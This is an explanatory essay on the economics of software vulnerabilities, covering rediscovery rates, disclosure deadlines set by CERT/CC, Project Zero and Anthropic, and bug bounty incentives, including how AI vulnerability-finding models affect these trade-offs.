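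On another mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question, but that fairly obvious and serious bugs often survive for years without anyone publishing them. Both observations make sense if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Other people would often find the same easy flaws as Simon, while thousands of harder ones remained undiscovered. Rescorla's paper also allows for this possibility, but if flaws do vary this much, no single value of p can settle whether to disclose a particular one.

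### Old code and new code

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tried to answer Rescorla with better data. Rescorla had used the ICAT vulnerability database, which sometimes omitted older affected versions and so made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead used the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to work out when each flaw had entered the code.

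The study covered 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years from May 1998. Of these, 87 were present in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model, the estimated rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, leaving roughly 42 unfound.

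This is good evidence that reports of old flaws can decline, but the decline was slow even in a system with unusually careful developers. Finding half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years. The researchers also counted some groups of related flaws as one, which may have made depletion look faster than it was.

Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, could not measure search effort. If half as many people had looked for flaws in the later years, reports could have halved even if flaws were not running out. Not knowing the search effort also makes it hard to explain why code that arrived with OpenBSD 2.4, which added encryption software, had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. The new code may have been worse, or it may have attracted more people looking for flaws.

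Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found another sign that effort matters when they examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more reports may have brought in more people. Either way, a falling number of fixes doesn't by itself show that fewer flaws are left.

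Developers also add flaws while removing others. Later versions introduced 53 of the 140 OpenBSD flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, covering 263 OpenBSD flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure over time, but that today's developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Firefox had nearly ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, but its flaws lasted less time on average. A program can therefore have many flaws even if its developers fix each one fairly quickly.

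The longer record makes Rescorla's pessimism look too strong for these two programs. But it includes only the flaws people reported. The programs are also not typical, because both have developers who actively look for security flaws, and many widely used programs do not.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery studies directly examine how often different people find the same flaws. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) gained rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half used flaws that were still publicly unknown. The researchers estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery, with about a quarter lasting no more than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After one year, outsiders had found and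 disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given collection.

These lifetimes weaken Rescorla's reason for thinking that secret attacks add little cost. If an attacker can keep a flaw secret for years instead of a month, S could be much larger than Rescorla supposed. But we can't tell from the average lifetime how often anyone used these exploits, and an owner may use an exploit sparingly to keep it secret.

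A rediscovery rate needs a time period because the break-even point for disclosure depends on it. With p at 5.7%, secret attacks would have to cost about 16.5 times as much as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile in Rescorla's model. But if outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would find about 44% within ten years, and secret attacks would need to cost only 1.25 times as much, ignoring discounting.

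Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in flaws reported to vendors. Two or more parties had reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the study. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, though the Android data covered only 2016 and 2017.

These figures are corrected. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes soon after the original paper came out. The team had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revised version counts a duplicate only if two different parties reported the flaw. Google's testing system can still be one of them, which makes sense if the aim is to measure whether Google would have found the flaw anyway.

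| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment's 2005 study, as Herr and colleagues describe it | Flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credited more than one party | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws behind privately held exploits, 2002–2016 | Outsiders found and disclosed the flaw within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL | Different parties reported the flaw | 12.7% |

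Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each source includes. The RAND collection contains flaws that skilled people found, turned into working exploits and kept secret. A flaw that many people could find is less likely to last in such a collection. Vendors' databases contain whatever people report, including flaws that several people find at about the same time.

The studies also differ in how long people had to find the same flaw. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Some of that clustering must be real. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. But people have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has patched it, so a vendor that patches quickly will see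 fewer late rediscoveries, even if many people would otherwise have found the flaw.

None of these rates exactly measures p in Rescorla's formula, the chance that an attacker will find the flaw. In her slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defined the collision rate as the share of flaws that others discover and disclose, so it doesn't count discoveries that an attacker or intelligence agency keeps secret. The 5.7% is therefore best read as a minimum for independent discovery by anyone, and the true rate could be much higher.

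A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which gave limited evidence of how often others find the same vulnerabilities as the agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. That would be a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

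### Patches that leave the mistake in place

Counting flaws one by one also assumes that a patch removes the whole flaw, but it may block only the route that one exploit took. Even if the patch is complete, programmers may have made the same mistake elsewhere in the code. In either case, an attacker who has studied the original flaw has a head start on finding a variant.

By mid-June 2022, Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days and studies those that attackers use, knew of 18 that attackers had used that year. Project Zero researcher Maddie Stone reported that at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. Stone argued that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18.

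This sample includes only attacks that somebody detected. Analysts who have just studied a flaw may be better at recognising variants of it, so variants could make up a smaller share of undetected attacks. Still, nine variants out of 18 is far more than we would expect if each discovery were independent of the last. Anderson's example assumes that independence, since Paddy learns nothing from one bug about where to look for the next.

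Variants can help defenders for the same reason. Mozilla's developers found their Firefox flaw by looking for the pattern behind the Chrome attack, and a vendor can search its own code the same way before it releases a patch. This is a smaller version of Anderson's idea of removing many bugs with one change. Vendors get more from a report if they treat it as evidence of a recurring mistake, but counting patches won't show whether they did.

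### When software does the searching

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. One flaw Anthropic described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

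That flaw was therefore present for nearly all of the 22 years that Shi and colleagues studied, in a system that people had audited repeatedly. Its discovery shows that a falling number of reports may partly reflect the limits of the people searching, and that a new kind of searcher can find what they missed. We can't infer from a single discovery how many other flaws remain.

Anderson's example suggests what could happen if both sides searched much faster. If Paddy and Brian each had 1,000 times as many hours, Brian would have 10 billion hours a year, enough for an average bug to show up ten times. By the end of the year, he would have missed only about 45 of the million bugs. Paddy would find about 100 bugs before Brian did, nearly all in the first few months.

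At the old speed, Paddy would also have found about 100 bugs before Brian, but over several centuries. Faster search on both sides would concentrate the same number of attacks in a short, dangerous period, after which Paddy would find almost nothing. This is encouraging for defenders, but it assumes that Brian starts no later than Paddy, developers fix every bug at once, users install every patch immediately, and nobody adds new bugs. Fixing a million bugs would be much harder than finding them. Anderson joked that Microsoft would start ignoring Brian because he sent so many reports, and maintainers now face a real flood of reports written with AI.

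Rediscovery should also rise if many people run similar models on the same code, though this is an inference from how the models work, and direct evidence is still thin. OpenAI says its tool Codex Security independently flagged vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. That 67% rate is far above the rates in the earlier studies, but with only six flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. OpenAI also chose the example, and a pattern that matches a flaw is not necessarily a working exploit.

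If the true rate were near 67%, keeping a flaw secret would be hard to defend. At that rate, disclosure would reduce total damage in Rescorla's model as long as secret attacks did more than half as much damage as public ones. But AI could also make public attacks more damaging by helping attackers turn a patch into an exploit before users install it. RAND's median time for developing an exploit from a known flaw was 22 days. A shorter time would increase the damage from public attacks (A) and raise the break-even probability again.

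Similar models may also miss the same flaws. If so, defenders who run the model that attackers use could remove most of the flaws those attackers could find, even if many others remained. A better model would expose a new batch, much as a newly understood type of flaw did in Cramer's account. Giving defenders the better model first lets them start on that batch before attackers do, but the head start only helps if they can get patches onto people's computers before it runs out.

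## Does publishing a flaw help defenders or attackers?

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. Telling the vendor allows it to patch the flaw. Publishing the flaw lets users take precautions, but attackers can read about it too. Security researchers have argued about this for decades, and the debate revived in November 2026, when Google and Anthropic both announced that they would give vendors less time before publishing the flaws they find.

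### Secrecy, full disclosure and a compromise

Under a policy of secrecy, the finder tells nobody, or tells only the vendor and never publishes. A flaw does no harm while attackers don't know about it, and publication reveals it to all of them at once. By Rescorla's calculation, secrecy is better when rediscovery is rare. But a vendor that never expects publication has little reason to fix the flaw quickly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that secrecy often fails, because finders who see no responsible way to publish may go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

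Full disclosure means publishing a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. Most people on both sides of the debate agree that this increases attacks, as Bilge and Dumitras explain in *Before We Knew It* (2012). Supporters count on the increase to give vendors a strong reason to patch. Users also learn of the danger immediately, and some can switch off the affected feature until a patch is available.

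Most large organisations now follow coordinated disclosure, a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. This gives the vendor a head start on attackers, while the deadline keeps up the pressure to fix the flaw. Much of the practical argument is about how long to wait, since no delay would amount to full disclosure and an endless one to secrecy.

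### From 45 days to 90, and down to 30

The US Defense Department's research agency set up CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet. At first CERT/CC usually held back details until vendors had a fix, and people who disliked the wait published flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. CERT/CC (2000) then announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, with or without a patch. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that the delay helped attackers, who didn't need 45 days, and that people would criticise CERT/CC whatever it did.

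CERT/CC still applies its 45-day rule, but it may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It doubts that a shorter deadline would help, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. When Apple and Microsoft missed the deadline, Project Zero published the flaws in their products. After the resulting dispute, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From 2021 it also waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch.

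On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of that extra wait in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report, even if the vendor has only just released a patch, and it will shorten the 90-day period in two steps. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic |
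|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Announced changes | None | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | May publish sooner | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extra wait after a patch | None stated | None | 45 days, falling to 30 in January 2027 |

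Both companies give AI as the reason. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers have similar tools. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither company published a rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't check how much the risk has grown.

The benefit of a shorter disclosure deadline depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. At RAND's old estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance is about 1.4% during a 90-day wait and 0.5% during a 30-day wait. If AI has raised the yearly chance to 50%, those figures become 16% and 5.5%, so the shorter deadline could prevent about ten discoveries for every 100 flaws, instead of one. But it prevents them only if the vendor patches sooner. If the vendor misses the 30-day deadline, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, when even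 at the higher rate there was only about a one-in-ten chance that someone would have found it in the next two months.

### One flaw, day by day

An example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which Silvanovich's rule replaced, helps trace what attackers know at each stage. A programmer introduces a flaw, the vendor releases the software, and users are exposed from that day, even if nobody discovers the flaw for years. An attacker may find it before any researcher does, but Bilge and Dumitras point out that it is generally impossible to tell afterwards who found it first.

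On day 0 a researcher reports the flaw to the vendor. Users are no safer yet, and attackers usually learn nothing. However, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report. An attacker who reads the notice learns which product has a flaw, but not what the flaw is.

The vendor releases a patch on day 47. Users who install it immediately are safe, but attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch. Silvanovich thinks AI has made this so quick that defenders should assume attackers have an exploit as soon as the patch appears, though she calls that assumption imperfect.

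With open-source software, attackers may learn of a flaw even earlier, because developers of a shared component often publish the corrected code before the makers of products that use the component have passed the fix on to their users. Willis's early notices were meant to shorten that gap by alerting those makers.

Project Zero publishes the technical details on day 77. Less skilled attackers can then use them, and so can defenders who want to check whether someone has already broken in. If skilled attackers had already learned everything from the patch on day 47, the 30-day wait mostly kept the details from these two groups.

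Many users are still exposed on day 77. Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If that delay started on day 47 and the same share of unpatched organisations installed the patch each day, only about 21% would have it by day 77, and half would still lack it on day 134. Browsers and phones that update themselves get patched much faster. For the slower organisations, a 30-day wait covers only a small part of the time they are exposed.

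### Attacks before and after publication

Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before and after flaws were disclosed. They used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software, including the programs each computer had downloaded since February 2008. Once a flaw became public and Symantec had identified malicious files that exploited it, the researchers searched the download records to see when those files had first appeared.

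They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had identified as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in that time.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus companies learn what to look for when a flaw becomes public. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection, though that alone is unlikely to explain a rise of several orders of magnitude.

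The study also can't separate the effect of publishing a description from that of releasing a patch, since the two often happen together. Its method missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed for the period. The yearly counts in the paper add up to 43 rather than 31, so it may have missed more. Many of the missed attacks used files that changed with each copy, or targeted too few people to show up even among 11 million computers.

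Attackers may also speed up when they expect disclosure. In the two weeks before one flaw became public in 2011, attackers sent 15 organisations the file that had compromised the security company RSA, apparently to use it as much as they could. A disclosure deadline could cause the same rush if attackers learned about it.

Recent figures suggest that attackers now act within days. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. The average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days, and 71% of the exploitation began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The three-day figure may be a median, since a mean that low would be surprising if 29% took longer than a week. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives similar results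 for 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them and within the week for another 27%.

These samples include only flaws that attackers exploited, but most flaws are never exploited. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers had seen attacks on only about one in 431 of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't started yet. Still, publishing an ordinary flaw usually leads to no detectable attack.

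The same research suggests that attackers are exploiting published flaws more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, so flaws that were already public account for about 60% of the increase. Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into exploits, but its counts don't show what tools the attackers used.

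In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) found a median of 272 days between publication and listing for 1,656 flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. This is weak evidence against the claim that attackers act within days, because the delay is a poor measure of their speed. CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack, and it started the catalogue only in 2021, when many of the flaws were already old. The figure does suggest that old flaws remain worth exploiting, which would not be true if everyone installed patches promptly.

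### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

The case for publishing before a fix exists depends heavily on whether pressure makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared how long vendors took to patch publicly disclosed flaws and flaws that only the vendor knew about, and concluded that disclosure speeds up patches. But a plot of their data from 2001 to 2003 on the blog Shape of Code (2016) did not show public flaws being patched faster, contrary to the popular view.

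A simple plot of patch times for public and private flaws could hide a real effect of publicity. If finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, private flaws will get faster patches even if publicity would have sped up every patch. A fair comparison needs public and private flaws of similar severity from similar vendors.

Project Zero's record is encouraging but has no comparison group. By early 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reported flaws within 90 days, according to a post by Willis quoted in TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*. He credited the deadline with part of the improvement. But vendors may take a detailed report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger, with or without a deadline.

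Maintainers also have to believe the deadline. Anthropic admitted in November that some of its reports of high and critical flaws had passed the 90-day limit without being published, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension protected users of software that still had no patch, but it also gave other maintainers a reason to expect extra time.

Faster patches may be lower in quality. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model how a vendor responds to a deadline set by a planner. In their model, the deadline affects both how soon the patch arrives and how good it is. Bilge and Dumitras cite research suggesting that more than 10% of security patches contain bugs of their own. A rushed patch that blocks only one exploit could also leave behind variants like those Stone found.

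### Who bears the cost of a short deadline

Vendors told Google's Project Zero that cutting its disclosure deadline immediately would give attackers unfixed flaws. They also worried that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero found before more dangerous ones that had no deadline, and warned that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline gradually.

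Silvanovich opposes setting deadlines by severity, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives vendors 15 more days for less serious flaws. Anthropic's rule makes more sense when engineers are short of time, because expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity. But a single deadline is easier to automate and leaves nothing to negotiate, which matters to a team that reports several flaws a week.

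Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they don't have more time to fix flaws when deadlines are shorter. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic says it includes a patch with its reports where possible and agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports. That reduces the work, but someone who knows the program still has to check that the patch is correct.

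Users who patch slowly have the most to lose from early publication. Some could patch faster, but others run hospitals or factories, where they may have to test a patch and then stop equipment that people depend on to install it. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, that organisations patching once a month are now slower than disclosure. But he thought the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

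Researchers want credit for their work, and publication lets others check it and learn from it. Researchers also need a way to make an unresponsive vendor act, and they give up most of that leverage if they promise never to publish.

### Governments as finders and regulators

Intelligence agencies want some flaws to stay unpatched so that they can break into the computers of foreign governments, terrorists or criminals. A patch would protect those targets along with everyone else. US agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments weigh the value of using a newly discovered flaw against the danger to the public if the government keeps it secret. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, but outsiders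 can't judge how well officials follow them because the deliberations are secret.

The National Security Agency spent years exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Nobody had to rediscover the flaw, because the Shadow Brokers had obtained the agency's own exploit. Officials who consider only the chance of rediscovery will underestimate the risk of keeping a flaw secret.

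Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

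The law doesn't require manufacturers to report flaws that nobody has exploited, or to publish technical details. While legislators were negotiating it, security experts objected that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and thieves. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws reduces that danger, since at least one attacker already knows about each of them, but a leak could still reveal them to many more attackers. The law also allows the national team to delay sharing a report with other countries' teams for security reasons.

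### When publication helps

Publication does the most good when a fix exists, users can install it quickly, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. A flaw in an online service is the easiest case. Once the company has repaired its servers, users have nothing to install, and publishing the flaw lets other companies check their own servers for the same mistake.

A flaw in equipment that controls a power station is much harder to handle, because installing the patch may take months. In such cases, Anthropic will agree on a longer disclosure timeline with the vendor. The extra time helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw.

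If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, secrecy protects fewer people, and a warning can help even before there is a patch. The vendor can tell users to disconnect a device or turn off a feature without explaining how the attack works. Silvanovich urges vendors to prepare such measures in advance, including ways to disable vulnerable code temporarily. For abandoned software, the most useful thing to publish may be advice to stop using it.

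## What do bug bounties buy?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It is meant to encourage finders to tell the vendor at all, whereas disclosure rules govern how long they wait before publishing. Netscape was an early user of bounties in 1995, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi and colleagues, 2023). Google paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, 40% more than the year before, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ (*Користувачі самі винні*, 2026). Yet in 2026 several well-known programmes, including one of Google's, closed or stopped accepting reports.

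### The finder's choice

Someone who has found a flaw can report it, sell it to an exploit broker, use it, publish it or do nothing. An exploit broker buys working exploits and resells them, often to governments. The expected payoff of each choice is roughly:

q × (M + R) − w − ℓ × L

Here q is the chance that the choice succeeds, M is the money, R is the value of a better reputation, w is the cost of any further work, ℓ is the chance of legal trouble and L is what that trouble would cost. The chance of a duplicate lowers q, because vendors usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. The formula leaves out the time already spent finding the flaw, since the finder can't get it back.

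The figures in this example are invented:

| Choice | q | Money | Reputation | Further work | Expected legal cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the vendor | 90% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| Sell to a broker | 60% | $100,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Use it for crime | 30% | $200,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $100,000 | −$55,000 |
| Publish it | 90% | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
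| Do nothing | – | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The broker offers more than three times the bounty, but reporting is still worth $5,000 more to the finder. A broker wants a reliable exploit, which takes more work than a report. The broker may also reject the exploit, or stop paying if the vendor patches the flaw. The finder also estimates a 5% chance that the sale leads to a legal problem costing $300,000. Any moral objection to selling would widen the gap.

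Atefi and colleagues note that a bounty programme gives hackers permission to test the product. Without that permission, a finder who saw the same 5% legal risk in reporting would expect only $20,000 from the vendor and would do better selling to the broker. Selling would also pay better if the chance of a duplicate rose from 10% to more than about 22%, unless the broker cut its price because other people were likely to find the flaw.

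Real brokers can offer far more than the one in this example. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, say that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. If the broker in the example offered $1 million, the vendor would need a bounty of about $624,000 to match it. Few vendors would pay that, so for the most valuable exploits they depend heavily on the finder's conscience and fear of the law. For most other flaws there may be no broker to outbid, and a modest bounty only has to make writing a report worthwhile.

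### Information and its price

A bounty most obviously buys a vendor information about flaws it hasn't fixed. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 Chrome bounties, averaging roughly $1,160. Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 Firefox bounties, or $3,000 each. The reports that earned bounties led to 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

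The Chrome and Firefox bounties were cheap compared with hiring. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. One developer would have had to find 167 flaws a year to match the Chrome programme. But the comparison leaves out the time engineers spent checking reports, including worthless ones, which was easier to ignore in 2013 than it is now.

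Bounties have also been productive for hardware. Intel said that 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed in 2020 came through its programme, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

Some of this information would have reached the vendor anyway, and in those cases the bounty buys only earlier notice. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) introduced a four-day grace period after a code change that exposes a flaw, so that Mozilla doesn't pay for obvious mistakes its own systems catch in that time. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the serious flaws that outsiders report to Google differ from those its staff would have found.

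In theory, a bounty can also show how hard a product is to break. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a proposal by Ozment, who later worked on the OpenBSD study, for a reward that rises steadily until somebody claims it. A finder who waits earns more, but a rival may report the flaw first. If the reward reaches $50,000 and nobody has claimed it, finding a flaw probably costs more than that. This inference holds only if capable people know about the reward, look for flaws and have no better offer, such as one from a broker.

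Most vendors publish a price list instead of running an auction, but changes to the list can still be informative. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues at Google studied 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. They calculated elasticities, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

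| | Flaws a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 |

Reports of flaws in the most sensitive products responded most strongly to the higher rewards. Google received three more of them a month on average, and their share of all reported flaws rose from about 1% to about 7%. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google received few such reports before July 2024 at least partly because the old rewards were too low to make the search worthwhile, so the small number didn't show that few flaws remained.

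The evidence that the total increased is weaker. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found no clear effect on the overall count, and the overall increase disappeared when the researchers left out cloud products, which got their own programme that October. The increase in flaws from the most sensitive products remained when cloud products were left out, and two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no comparable increase.

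Extra reports were expensive because Google also paid the higher rates for flaws it would have received anyway. Multiplying the averages gives monthly payments of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. Google therefore paid about $149,000 more a month for 13 more flaws, or about $11,500 per additional flaw, nearly eight times the old average payment. The change may still have been worthwhile, since many of the additional flaws were unusually dangerous, but a vendor that wants more reports of every kind should expect to pay much more for each additional one.

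### More testers, for a while

A bounty can attract testers with skills that the vendor's staff lack. The US Defense Department's first programme, Hack the Pentagon, opened to more than 1,400 hackers in 2016, and one of them found a flaw within 13 minutes, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*. The programme brought in 138 reports for $75,000.

Maillart and colleagues studied how long such enthusiasm lasts in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Programmes with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many valid reports. But a popular product may attract more researchers and also contain more flaws, so recruiting more people might not have the same effect.

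A researcher's expected payoff within a single programme fell with each flaw found. In the study's model, the expected payoff from the k-th flaw is the probability of finding k flaws multiplied by the cumulative reward. Within one programme, the probability fell in proportion to k^−1.85 while the reward rose in proportion to k^1.40. The expected payoff was therefore proportional to k^−0.45, and at the tenth flaw it was about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes together it rose slightly with k, so researchers did better by moving between programmes than by staying with one. The model leaves out the effort of searching, and including it would probably make staying even less attractive.

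The rate of reports to a typical programme fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so it was about 40% of its week 1 level by week 10 and about 16% by week 100. Some of this decline was probably due to bugs running out, but some of it came from people leaving. In the researchers' simplest statistical model, each new programme launched in a given month meant about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

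This helps with a problem in Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study, which didn't measure search effort. If reports to one company's bounty programme fall when another company launches its own, the likely reason is that researchers are searching elsewhere, since the launch doesn't make the first company's software safer. The fall in reports is therefore poor evidence that the software is secure.

Higher pay may also draw researchers away from other programmes rather than increase their total number. After Google raised its rewards, the number of people submitting a first report each month stayed about the same, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, users of those companies' products lost some of the benefit that Google gained.

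### Do bounties keep flaws from criminals?

The strongest claim for bounties is that they divert flaws from the illicit market. *Bug Bounty of Last Resort* (2021), which argues for wider use of bounties, says they reduce the availability of zero-days and exploits to malicious actors. This plausibly happens to some extent, because the finder's choice in the example depends on the size of the bounty. But a study of reports to vendors can't show that it does, since people who report a flaw may never have considered selling it.

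A good test of whether bounties divert flaws from brokers and criminals would track sales as well as reports. If a vendor raised its bounty for one type of flaw and this drew finders away from brokers, brokers should have fewer exploits of that type to buy, and might offer more for them. But brokers and criminals don't publish their sales. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out changes in brokers' offers during their study, and knew of no research on how readily finders move between programmes.

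A bounty can also hurt the illicit market without changing any seller's mind, if an honest researcher happens to report a flaw that a broker already holds. Ablon and Bogart's low rediscovery rate suggests this happened slowly for the exploits in their collection. It would happen faster if researchers looked for the same flaws as attackers. Atefi and colleagues, who studied Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, recommend giving outside researchers more incentive to look for the types of flaws attackers are likely to exploit.

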